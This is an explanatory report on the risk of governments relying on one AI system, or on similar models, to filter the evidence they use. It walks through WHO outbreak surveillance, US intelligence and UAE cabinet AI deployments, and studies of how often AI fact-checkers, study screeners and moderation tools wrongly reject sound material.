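# Epistemic monoculture: the risks of one AI system filtering the evidence governments rely on

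## How evidence reaches a government, and where AI now filters it

Governments base their decisions on material that other people gather, such as embassy cables, spies' reports, disease notifications, research studies and replies to public consultations. Ministers read only a small fraction of it. Staff sort the material, judge how far to trust it and summarize it, and software now does a growing part of that work. An evidence filter is a system that determines which items of evidence officials see, or how prominently and with what credibility rating those items appear. A clerk with a checklist can be an evidence filter, but increasingly the filter is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to read and write prose.

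Epistemic monoculture is a state in which many decision-makers form beliefs through the same method or system, and so share its errors. The term comes from farming, where planting a single crop variety exposes every field in a region to the same blight. In the opposite state, polyculture, different decision-makers use different systems. Researchers use the term "monoculture" in different ways. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) uses Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett's 2024 distinction between monocultures of knowers, where the people doing science share a standpoint, and monocultures of knowing, where they share a way of doing it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) uses the term for forecasters who defer to AI systems with the same failure modes. The worry about governments is closest to this last use, because agencies that all relied on one filter would all miss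 the same evidence.

### One report on its way up

*Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) uses a worked example to show how the World Health Organization (WHO) handles news of a possible outbreak. A media article mentions unexpected deaths and a rise in cases of fever, vomiting and diarrhoea. An analyst at headquarters finds it through Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS). This system collects news, social media posts, official websites and expert blogs, and uses language-processing software to help people screen them. The analyst suspects cholera, compares the article with other reports and past trends, and finds that cholera is rare in the area and that a surprisingly large share of the patients are dying. Disease experts agree that the report is worth pursuing. The next day, WHO's country office confirms it with the health ministry. WHO completes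 a risk assessment within two or three days, then posts a notice on a closed website for member states, and finally publishes a public bulletin.

The article has passed through collection, triage, credibility rating, synthesis and briefing. Filtering can happen at any of these stages, and the harm it can do depends on which one.

At collection, the filter can work only with what its sources carry. EIOS took in about 80,000 articles a day from more than 13,000 sources in 2022, and up to 200,000 a day in the worst period of the pandemic, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS)* (2022). But if a province's only newspaper publishes in a language the system doesn't cover, its articles never arrive, and nobody ever decides to reject them. *Event-based surveillance in the Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the Korean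 disease agency's use of EIOS, asked for more sources in more languages for this sort of reason.

Most items are discarded at triage. The Korean team drew 425 events from 99,945 articles between June and October 2023, or 0.4%. Most of the rest were presumably irrelevant or repeated the same news, but the figure gives a sense of how much a useful filter has to discard. At WHO, triage analysts can discard a potential signal, watch it, or send it for verification. They discard a watched item if it does not reach the required standard within a week or two. An automated filter does something similar when it rejects items that score below a threshold. It may instead only rank items, but an analyst with an hour to spare will not reach an article at position 4,000, so the effect is the same as rejecting it.

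The next step is to decide whether to believe the article. WHO, which has a presence in 147 countries, territories and areas, asks people on the spot. The Joint Research Centre's 2022 account of EIOS also lists an experimental misinformation detector that judged articles by their style and tone. A badly written post by a village nurse could fail the detector's test and still be true, and once it has a low rating, everyone further up the chain reads it with that rating in mind.

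Synthesis and briefing bring another danger because the AI summarises evidence at these stages and can omit important context. WHO's in-depth risk assessment covers the potential harm to health, the chance of spread and whether the authorities can control the outbreak. A summary of a cholera outbreak could report the number of cases correctly but leave out the reason for alarm, which is that cholera hardly ever occurs in that province. The official reading the briefing would see no sign of the omission.

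WHO has some protection against this because EIOS is not its only source of information. National authorities can notify WHO directly, field reports arrive by email, and a separate system covers threats that pass between animals and people. If the filter drops an article about an outbreak, WHO may still learn of the outbreak through one of these channels.

### Two errors, and a trap in their names

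A filter can make two kinds of error. Wrong rejection is discarding sound evidence or marking it as unreliable, as when the filter discards an article about a real outbreak. Wrong acceptance is passing unreliable evidence as sound. For a given filter, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

The research literature's terms for these errors are easy to misread because their meaning depends on what the software is designed to find. Fact-checking and moderation software is designed to find bad items, so a "positive" is an item it flags, and a wrong rejection is a false positive. Study-screening software is designed to find the few papers that belong in a research review among the thousands that a search turns up, so a "positive" is a paper it keeps, and a wrong rejection is a false *negative*. A screening tool with a false negative rate of 5% therefore loses one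 relevant study in twenty, while a fact-checker with the same rate lets through one false claim in twenty.

People were rating evidence long before language models. In medicine, a well-known procedure called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) sorts the evidence on a question into four levels of certainty, from high to very low. Randomised trials normally start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then mark the evidence down if the studies are prone to bias, contradict one another, cover the wrong patients or outcomes, or give imprecise estimates, or if less favourable studies seem to have gone unpublished. They can also mark it up, for instance when an effect is very large. Many intelligence services use a cruder system, with a letter for how reliable the source is and a number for how credible the information is.

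Reviewers still have to use judgement, and two careful reviewers can disagree about whether a bias is serious. But reviewers using GRADE are supposed to record where they marked the evidence down and why, so that someone else can find the step in dispute. A language model can produce a credibility score without any such record.

### Three arrangements that look alike

Talk of "one AI for the whole government" can refer to at least three different things.

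A *central filter* is one system, with one set of instructions and one threshold, that screens all agencies' material. Its decision on the outbreak report therefore applies to every agency.

With a *shared model*, each agency runs its own filter, but they all buy the same underlying model. The health ministry might tell its filter to keep anything unusual while the finance ministry sets a stricter threshold, so the two filters can give different results. A weakness in the model itself, such as a language it reads badly, would still affect both. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which covers AI agents that work together, rates the risk of monoculture as highest when all the agents use the same base model.

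*Similar models* are harder to spot, because agencies may be buying from rival companies. The rival models may still have learned from much the same text, such as the Common Crawl archive of web pages, and then been trained on human feedback in similar ways. *Risk Analysis Techniques* gives both as reasons why different models can share biases. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, similarly predicts that if most people rely on agents with overlapping training data and similar objectives, the agents' behaviour may converge, and certain ways of framing problems and weighing evidence will win out. Finding out how far that has happened requires measuring it, not just counting vendors.

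The remedies also differ. Repairing a central filter once fixes it for everyone who uses it. Agencies that share a model can each change their own instructions, but usually only the company that built the model can fix the model itself. A second supplier helps only to the extent that its model makes different mistakes.

### What governments were using in 2026

American intelligence agencies offer the clearest examples. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* describes plans for AI "coworkers" in the agency's analytic platforms that would help with triage, flag trends, draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports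 a two-year timetable for adding them to all of those platforms. Ellis said the tools would not do the analysts' thinking for them. Still, key judgments are the conclusions at the start of an assessment and often the only part a busy reader gets to, so a tool that drafts them works very near the end of the pipeline.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, is more concerned with the beginning of the process, when analysts sift through raw data. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that the agency's cybersecurity chief expected work that takes days or weeks to go "much faster". According to GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*, people at the NSA give final approval that the AI systems comply with laws and regulations. This approval does not check whether a message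 that the system passed over was important. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, already circulates AI-generated products with a standard notice. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* quotes the agency's director as saying that the notice tells readers the product "has not been touched by human hands".

Outside intelligence work, governments use more ordinary tools. A British government tool groups consultation replies by theme, and teams that review research for policy use software to screen long lists of abstracts. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) announced in June that it was moving its policy search tool onto GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, starting with Google's Gemini. A search tool also filters evidence, because it determines which documents appear first.

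No government is known to put all its evidence through one filter. In the United States, agencies use a mix of systems. GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users by September 2026 in a workforce of about 3 million (Fortune, 2026). It offered only Gemini at launch, which made it a large case of a shared model, but has since added ChatGPT and Grok. The Defense Intelligence Agency has been building its own platform in what *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption* (Edwards, 2026) describes as a 90-day sprint. Ellis wants the CIA to buy from several vendors so that no single company can constrain it. This protects the agency against one supplier's refusal, but whether it also protects against shared mistakes depends on how similar the suppliers' models are.

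Even so, some federal purchasing and legislation encourages agencies to share AI systems. The General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, negotiated a 50% discount on ChatGPT models for agencies, with a 27-month term due to start in October 2026. More than 25 agencies were using its common platform for testing AI tools, USAi, by June, and MeriTalk (2026) reported a plan to add 60 more by the end of the year. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), the US Congress told the intelligence agencies to adopt policies that promote sharing commonly used AI systems, including model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The same section asks for contract terms that encourage competition among suppliers, so the law supports both shared systems and a range of suppliers.

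The United Arab Emirates comes closest to having a central filter. In June 2025 its prime minister announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet and of the boards of all federal entities from January 2026 (The National, 2025). The Cabinet has since approved a "Cabinet AI Advisor" made up of 32 specialised advisors. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the system analyses the subjects that come before the Cabinet and makes recommendations from "an approved set of inputs and sources". It also serves the ministerial council, which, as the Dubai Media Office explains elsewhere, reviews the policies and legislation that federal entities submit. A single system therefore analyses what reaches the top of government, but it works on proposals late in the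 process, and there is no sign that it decides what a ministry's own experts or the intelligence services read.

EIOS is the closest existing system to a single shared filter. More than 110 countries use it, and WHO added AI functions in version 2.0 (WHO, 2025). But it covers only one subject, and national teams make their own selections from what it collects. A single filter for all of a government's evidence is therefore hypothetical, extrapolated from parts that now exist separately.

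### The case for a single filter

The projection deserves attention because there are good reasons to build such a system, and the plainest is volume. Reading 80,000 articles a day at one minute each would take about 167 people working eight-hour shifts, not counting time for verification. Some kind of filter is therefore unavoidable, and if every agency needs one, it is wasteful for each to build its own. GSA makes that argument for USAi, where agencies can test tools "without duplicating resources".

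A shared system can also help a small team detect more than it could alone. Kim and colleagues found that the Korean agency, using EIOS, picked up eight events an average of 20 days before WHO listed them. The comparison somewhat overstates the software's advantage, since WHO posts an event only after verifying and assessing it, and the study was the agency's preliminary look at its own programme. Still, early notice is useful even when unconfirmed.

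A single filter also offers consistency, whereas ten agencies with ten filters may give the outbreak report ten different ratings for reasons unrelated to the outbreak. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type, in fields such as hiring and lending. It concludes that monoculture is "less problematic than its critics have supposed", because some common objections fail and others have force but are not decisive. This seriously challenges the view that uniformity is bad in itself, but it applies only partly to evidence. A rejected job applicant usually finds out and can complain, while the person who wrote a field report may never learn that nobody read it.

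Probably the best argument for a central filter is that there is one place to inspect and correct. Auditors would have a single threshold to test and a single set of records to search, and a repair would reach every agency at once. With thirty separate filters, someone has to find the same flaw thirty times, and the smallest agencies may never look. This assumes that the filter's operator keeps the rejected items and that somebody checks a sample of them. If the operator deletes them, auditors can examine only what the filter let through and can't tell what it wrongly rejected.

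Agencies can also get some of the consistency without a single filter. Under GRADE, many separate panels use the same criteria, but each does its own rating. Agencies could likewise share a rulebook and still disagree about a particular report, and they would then know which reports need a second look.

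## How often AI filters reject sound evidence

Suppose that 10,000 items reach an evidence filter and that 5% of them are unreliable. The filter rejects 90% of the unreliable items and only 5% of the sound ones. It therefore rejects 450 of the 500 unreliable items and 475 of the 9,500 sound ones, so 51% of the 925 rejected items are sound.

This happens because sound items outnumber unreliable ones by 19 to 1. A low error rate on a very large group can produce as many rejections as a high success rate on a small one. The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of incoming items that are in fact unreliable. Here is the same filter at three base rates:

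| Base rate | Unreliable items caught | Sound items rejected | Share of rejections that are sound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 85% | 95.0% |
| 5% | 450 of 500 | 475 of 9,500 | 51% | 94.8% |
| 30% | 2,700 of 3,000 | 350 of 7,000 | 11% | 93.5% |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, hardly changes from row to row, while the share of rejected items that are sound ranges from about a ninth to more than four-fifths. A useless filter can also have high accuracy. At a base rate of 5%, a system that let everything through would be right 95% of the time, more often than this one. Judging a filter's effect on evidence requires both of its error rates and the base rate of the incoming material.

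A single filter for a whole government would handle evidence from sources that differ in how often they are unreliable. Perhaps 1% of laboratory notifications and 30% of anonymous posts are unreliable. Auditors who checked only the rejected posts would find that nearly nine in ten deserved rejection, but they would not discover that most of the rejected laboratory notifications were sound.

The error rates in this example are invented. Measured rates are often higher, and most are for automated fact-checkers and tools that screen research studies.

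### How an automated fact-checker works

An automated fact-checker first picks out a claim that evidence could confirm or refute, such as "the province had 40 cases in May". It then searches a collection of documents, by keyword or by similarity of meaning, and keeps a handful of passages. Finally, a language model compares the claim with those passages and gives a verdict, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Some systems add fixed rules that can overturn a verdict if the passages don't seem to justify it.

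Errors can occur at each step. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced 293 claims through such a system to find where errors arose. One claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country. The search found a sentence explaining that the holiday honours those contributions. The model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule that requires a supporting passage for that verdict then changed it to "not enough information", so the final answer was wrong even though the system had found the evidence it needed.

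When the researchers gave the system small collections of the relevant evidence, its search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still labelled 34 claims "not enough information" when they had a definite answer. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of these. It declined to decide in 15 of those 33 cases, and the rules overturned its definite verdict in the other 18.

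Pavlíček and colleagues then had the system search full collections, including some 20 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and more elaborate search strategies did not restore it. They used a small model, so a leading one might lose less accuracy. But when they gave ten models from eight families identical passages, they again saw models declining to decide and rules overturning verdicts.

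When a fact-checking website labels a claim "not enough information", readers can still see the claim and judge it themselves. In an evidence filter, the same label may amount to a rejection, because an official who sees only confirmed items won't see the claim. The first report of an outbreak in a remote province could be missed this way, since no second source may support it yet.

### Political claims, with and without the answers

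Fact-checking results usually come as F1 scores, which combine two measures. For the label "false", precision is the share of the claims a model calls false that really are false. Recall is the share of all the false claims that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and stays low unless precision and recall are both high. A model that called every claim false would have perfect recall, but its poor precision would lower its score. With several labels, researchers often calculate F1 for each label and take the plain average, called macro F1. F1 also changes with the base rate. For finding unreliable items, the imaginary filter in the table has an F1 of 0.26 at a base rate of 1%, 0.63 at 5% and 0.89 at 30%.

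In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated between 2007 and October 2024. They compared all the models on 6,137 of these claims. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, which run from "true" down to "pants on fire" (false and ridiculous), or answer that it lacked the information.

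Without help, the standard models did badly, with macro F1 between about 0.1 and 0.3. Random labelling would score about 0.16 on this mix of claims. The smallest model, a version of Meta's Llama, labelled roughly 70% of all claims "mostly false" and almost never labelled a true claim "true". The six-label scale makes the models look worse than a simple filter would, because calling a true claim "mostly true" counts as an error, just as calling it "pants on fire" does.

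Models that reason at length before answering gained only 0.06 on average, and the best of them, OpenAI's o1, reached 0.38. The researchers call the gains from web search moderate overall, but those gains varied widely by company. With search, GPT-4o rose from 0.26 to 0.76 and its smaller version from 0.23 to 0.57, while two Gemini models got slightly worse and hardly ever cited a web page.

Curated material produced the largest improvement. DeVerna and colleagues had an older model summarise 24,451 PolitiFact articles and gave each tested model the three, six or nine summaries closest to the claim. Macro F1 rose by 233% on average, reaching 0.90 for GPT-4o without web search and 0.92 for the version with search.

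These scores need careful interpretation because every summary included PolitiFact's verdict. The six closest summaries included the right one 98% of the time, so a model mostly had to pick it out and copy the label. The researchers conclude that models can reason well enough over evidence and mainly lack access to the right information. Their experiment can't establish this because the information included the answer, so it measures access to human judgement. The web-search scores partly measure this too, because GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers. A ministry assessing a new field report would have no published verdict to look up.

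In the same study, the two GPT search models cited fact-checking sites most often, followed by news outlets and government websites. The researchers matched the sites to reliability ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news outlets, and to a measure of political lean based on which party's voters had shared each site on Twitter. The cited sources were mostly reliable and leaned left, even after the researchers removed PolitiFact itself.

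That could reflect a bias in the model or its search engine, or reliable outlets may happen to have more left-leaning audiences. DeVerna and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They measured the leaning of each outlet's audience, which is weak evidence of whether a particular article is slanted. Either way, a filter with this pattern would be less likely to find support for a claim that only less-favoured outlets had reported.

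### Tests of 2026 models

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are much more capable. Few published tests of the newer models include both error rates, but *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) does. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the fact-checking system they tested, but they have released its verdict on every claim so that others can check the score.

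The system's task is narrower than PolitiFact's. It receives a document and a claim, and decides without searching whether the document supports the claim. It queries two cheap, fast models, and adds a third, general-purpose frontier model unless the first two both confidently find the claim supported. Evidence against a claim counts only when two models agree on it. The test covered 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. In this paper, a "true positive" is a supported claim that the system keeps, not an item that it flags.

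The table gives results on a sample of 2,992 claims, on which Hobbs and Hinson also ran each of the three models alone. The last column applies each pair of rates to the earlier example of 10,000 items with a base rate of 5%.

| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Average of the two | Share of rejections that would be sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% | 81% |
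| Fast model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% | 75% |
| Fast model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% | 76% |
| Frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% | 83% |

The averages are within about two points of each other, so someone choosing by the average would hardly notice that the frontier model wrongly rejects almost twice as many supported claims as model A. All four would also do worse than the imaginary filter, and at least three-quarters of what they rejected would be sound. The last column is only a rough guide, because an unsupported claim in this test is not quite the same as unreliable evidence.

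One of the 11 datasets shows the effect without a hypothetical base rate, since it contains 15,102 supported claims and only 1,269 unsupported ones. The full system accepted 85% of the supported claims and rejected 91% of the unsupported ones, one of its better results, but about two-thirds of the claims it rejected were supported. On another dataset, drawn from Wikipedia, it accepted only 71% of the supported claims. In a sample of its errors there, the wrong rejections came mostly from strictness, such as refusing a fair paraphrase or objecting to a trivial missing detail.

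The results are no better when the software has to look for its own evidence. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) built a claim checker from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 with internet access, and compared its verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers on about 300 claims. It scored a macro F1 of 0.69 when choosing between true and false. Judging by the published averages, it rejected a little over a quarter of the claims that the experts accepted.

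Some of those rejections may have been right. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 cases in which the software had marked a claim false and the experts had marked it true, and found that 60% were either correct flags or real ambiguities. One response, for example, had stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The experts also often disagreed with each other, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Wilde and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to how strictly each expert applied the standard, for example when judging whether "most states" really hold some view.

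*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller check. On 200 claims, gpt-5-nano, a small model, agreed with each of two graduate students about 77% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 73% of the time. Measured error rates therefore include some honest disagreement about what counts as sound. This is a reason to distrust small differences between systems, but it hardly accounts for a filter rejecting a fifth or a quarter of what experts would keep.

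How much evidence gets rejected also depends on which checker an agency buys. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI-written answers on Reddit, one checker marked 28.8% of 2,000 claims as unsupported and another marked 11.0%. Only 8.7% of the claims failed both. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compared three checkers on 300 citations. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 83% to 92% of the citations, but their agreement on which citations to flag was only 0.27 to 0.30 out of 1. Overall agreement was high because most of the citations were sound and easy to agree on. This base rate hid the disagreement, much as base rates hide wrong rejections in an accuracy figure.

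Accuracy can also drop sharply when the subject changes. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) gave two general-purpose AI agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, tools for searching scientific papers and asked them to check claims with settled answers. Codex matched the accepted answer on 86% of the claims in one biology set, and Claude Code on 82% in another. On NUBASE, a set outside biology, Codex matched only 22% and Claude Code 19%, below the 34% expected from random answers, largely because they declined to give a verdict on around 60% of the claims. A government that had tested these agents only on biology would not have seen this drop.

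### Searching for studies and screening them

Governments rely on systematic reviews, in which researchers try to gather every study on a question before drawing a conclusion. A review can lose evidence at two early stages. During the search, reviewers query research databases and collect the results, often thousands of papers. During screening, they read each title and abstract and discard the papers that don't fit. Recall here means the share of relevant studies that reviewers keep, so every wrong rejection lowers it. Precision is the share of the kept papers that are relevant.

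AI has done far worse at searching. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies that compared AI with human reviewers. In the three that covered searching, the AI missed between 68% and 96% of the relevant studies that humans had found, with a median of 91%. In one of the three, ChatGPT spent five minutes on searches that took people 644 minutes.

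In the review's detailed results, AI screening wrongly excluded a median of 10% of relevant studies, with a range from 0% to 29%, and wrongly kept a median of 28% of irrelevant ones. The abstract, however, seems to give 28% as the median for relevant studies wrongly excluded.

The gap between searching and screening arises because the software processes every candidate paper when screening, and answers a fairly narrow question about each, but when searching it has to guess the words used in papers it hasn't seen. A query that requires one term too many can exclude hundreds of papers, and nothing in the results shows that they exist. Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checker was less accurate when it had to search full collections, probably for a similar reason.

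The 91% figure is an outdated estimate of what AI can do. The three search studies appeared in 2023 and 2024 and tested early chatbots, whereas current agents can run many searches, read the results and try again. The difference between searching and screening should remain, though, because screening can only work on what the search found.

Newer models have produced very different screening results. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, repeated the searches behind 25 reviews by Cochrane, which is known for careful medical reviews, and used GPT-5 to rank the 144,120 abstracts by how likely each was to belong in the review. The published reviews had included 1,123 of these papers. The researchers had decided beforehand that the tool would be highly useful if every included paper ranked in the top 500 or the top 15%.

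The top 15% of the ranked abstracts included 79% of the papers reporting a trial's main results and 65% of the supplementary papers, such as protocols and follow-up analyses. A reviewer who stopped there would have missed 315 papers, including 110 that reported main results. The reviewer would have had to read 89% of the abstracts to find every main-results paper and 96% to find every supplementary one. Sung and colleagues could not tell why these papers ranked so low.

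A model can decide on every paper and keep anything doubtful, instead of ranking the papers and stopping partway down the list. Malik and Goodlad used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 this way in *EVERY RECORD OR RANK AND STOP?*, a conference abstract from November 2026. On four Cochrane reviews with 1,268 records, the model kept all 100 abstracts that human screeners had kept, including all 49 papers that made it into the final reviews. Across 38 further topics, it kept 191 of 202 relevant records, a recall of 94.6%.

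These are by far the best figures for a general-purpose model, but both researchers work for the consultancy Cogience. The abstract also doesn't give the number of irrelevant papers the model kept, and a screener that kept everything would have perfect recall too. The perfect score is based on only 49 relevant papers, and a filter that lost 6% of relevant papers would have about a 1 in 20 chance of losing none of the 49.

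*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, on a sample of papers from 24 software engineering reviews. The models were right about 82% to 85% of the time, but on average they wrongly excluded 59% of the relevant papers. Seven older models had wrongly excluded 49%.

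About 79% of the papers in the sample were irrelevant, so a program that rejected every paper would have been right 79% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest accuracy, at 85%, but rejected 62% of the relevant papers. The much older GPT-4o had an accuracy of 80% and rejected 36% of them. Anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would therefore have picked the model that rejected far more relevant papers.

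Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are neighbouring versions, so the difference in model is unlikely to explain most of the gap between these two studies. The instructions differed, because Malik and Goodlad set up their system to put recall first. The subject matter differed too. Cochrane reviews usually specify the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome, while criteria in software engineering are often vaguer.

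Huotala and colleagues found that the share of relevant papers lost depended more on the review than on the model. Averaged over all the models, it ranged from none in one review to 91% in another. Rewriting the criteria more clearly helped only slightly. Government questions, such as whether a border is becoming less stable, are probably more like the vaguer review questions.

People also make mistakes when screening studies, and a fair test has to count them. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared how a lead reviewer, a team of four trained students and several AI models screened the same 1,131 records on the social meaning of gaze. The lead reviewer, the students and GPT-5.4 each kept 82% to 83% of the studies later confirmed as eligible, and passed on a similar number of papers for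 full reading. In one study that Clark and colleagues reviewed, non-experts excluded 38% of relevant papers, while ChatGPT excluded 5%.

On some material, an AI filter is as good as trained staff and far faster. People also make mistakes, so the case against an AI filter can't simply be that it makes them.

Training a model for one job can help too. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model for a single review. Out of 8,277 studies, it kept 91% of the relevant ones and rejected 86% of the irrelevant ones, and it gave the same answers on every run. But people had already rated more than 8,500 titles and abstracts for that review, so this result, like the PolitiFact one, depends on human judgements that a new question wouldn't have. The published rates also imply that only about 34 of the studies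 were relevant, so the 91% means that the model missed three of them.

### What a high average leaves out

Recall of 94.6% is good by this field's standards, but whether it is good enough depends on how the evidence will be used. If a decision depends on ten key reports and a filter keeps each with a probability of 94.6%, independently of the others, there is only a 57% chance that all ten get through. Losing one study in twenty may barely change an estimate of how common a disease is, but when the question is whether a new disease has appeared at all, the lost report may be the only one there was.

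The errors also follow a pattern. The few records missed in Malik and Goodlad's study had abstracts that lacked the term needed to decide whether to include them. This is a minor problem in medical research, where writers follow conventions and the full paper exists elsewhere. It would be more serious for reports from people who don't know the expected vocabulary, and a filter may then repeatedly reject sound evidence from the same groups.

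The same filter may also keep a study on one run and discard it on the next. Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same instructions and the same files. Recall was almost identical, but the results differed for 94 of the 1,131 records, including 29 eligible studies that one run kept and the other discarded. Overall recall can therefore be stable even though whether a particular report is kept depends partly on chance. A second run would recover some of the eligible studies that the first missed, but would mean more reading.

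Developers can reduce wrong rejections by setting the software to discard less. The screening tool described in *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) instructs its model, "when in doubt, include", and lets users adjust the threshold for inclusion, because the best setting depends on how common relevant papers are. Discarding less gives human readers more to read, and how much extra reading is justified to avoid losing a report is a value judgement.

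Another weakness of all these recall figures is that they depend on knowing which eligible studies the filter missed. Figalová and colleagues had to read a study in full to confirm that it was eligible, and they did so only for records that at least one of the screeners feeding the review had kept. They never checked the 209 records not passed on for full reading, and could not obtain another 63. The calculation leaves out any eligible studies among those, so true recall may be lower than the reported 82% to 83%.

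Cochrane reviews list the studies they include, which people chose carefully without the filter. Field reports have no such list, so an agency can estimate how often its filter wrongly rejects reports only by checking a sample of the rejected ones. Wrong acceptances are easier to measure because some accepted reports later turn out to be false.

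## What content moderation audits show about whose material is wrongly rejected

Wrong rejections do more damage when they repeatedly affect the same people. The best evidence on whether they do comes from content moderation, where social media companies decide which posts stay up and how widely they spread. Companies have automated much of this work, and outsiders have had unusually good opportunities to check it. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain each restriction they impose in a statement of reasons submitted to a public database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) draws on 630 million of these statements from eight platforms for the second half of 2025 alone.

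Moderation is a different job from vetting evidence. A moderator decides whether the rules permit a post, and its truth often doesn't matter, since the rules can prohibit a true statement as harassment and allow many false ones. Platforms mostly enforce their own terms and conditions, which were the basis for 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Moderators make roughly the same judgment as an evidence filter only when they apply rules on misinformation.

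Content moderation systems and credibility filters work in similar ways. Software scores a text, and a threshold determines whether it is accepted. Moderation audits are therefore good evidence about whose writing such software misclassifies, but much weaker evidence about how often a credibility filter would make the same errors.

### What a 5% average can hide

Suppose that 12,000 sound reports reach a filter. Of these, 10,000 come from sources who write the standard language of the capital, and the filter wrongly rejects 2% of them, or 200. The other 2,000 come from a region with its own dialect, and the filter wrongly rejects 20% of those, or 400. The overall rate of wrong rejection is 5%, but two-thirds of the 600 wrongly rejected reports come from the region, which supplied only a sixth of all the reports.

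An agency that tracked only the average error rate could report progress without helping the region. If developers halved the error rate for the larger group, the average would fall to about 4.2%, but the region would still lose one report in five.

The filter may also reject every report of the same event. When three reports use the same local word for an event and the filter rejects one because of that word, it will probably reject the other two. If its errors in the region were random, the chance of losing all three would be 0.8%. Officials normally count on several witnesses to make up for one lost report, but extra witnesses don't help much when their reports are rejected for the same reason.

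### How errors come to cluster

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. Developers usually train one on examples that people have labelled, and it learns which features of a text go with which label.

Errors can start with the choice of training examples. If few of them come from a particular language or group, the classifier has little to learn from. A large dataset can also be narrow. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes a hate speech dataset in which one author wrote 90% of the racist tweets. A classifier could do well on that dataset by recognising that person's habits.

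The people who label the examples then add their own judgements. Early tests of these classifiers looked at dialect, and Sap and colleagues found that markers of African-American English were more strongly associated with hate speech than markers of what they called White-aligned English. An annotator who doesn't know that a group uses a word in a friendly way may mark it as abuse. The classifier learns the mistake and repeats it on later posts that contain the word.

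Finally, the classifier learns to rely on individual words as shortcuts. In HateXplain, a dataset of short posts, annotators labelled as hateful 85% of the sentences containing certain neutral words for minority groups. On data like that, a program that treats the word itself as a warning sign will usually be right, but it will wrongly flag people who use the word innocently, many of whom belong to the group.

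Hartmann and colleagues looked for these effects in five commercial moderation services, which websites can use, free or for a fee, to score their users' posts. Between March and August 2024 they sent the services more than five million queries, drawn from four datasets in which half the texts were hateful and half acceptable. The table shows the share of acceptable texts that each service wrongly flagged.

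| Service | Partly machine-written statements (ToxiGen) | Long online comments (Civil Comments) | Posts with implied stereotypes (SBIC) | Short, explicit posts (HateXplain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective (from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw) | 1% | 3% | 22% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 17% | 9% | 41% |
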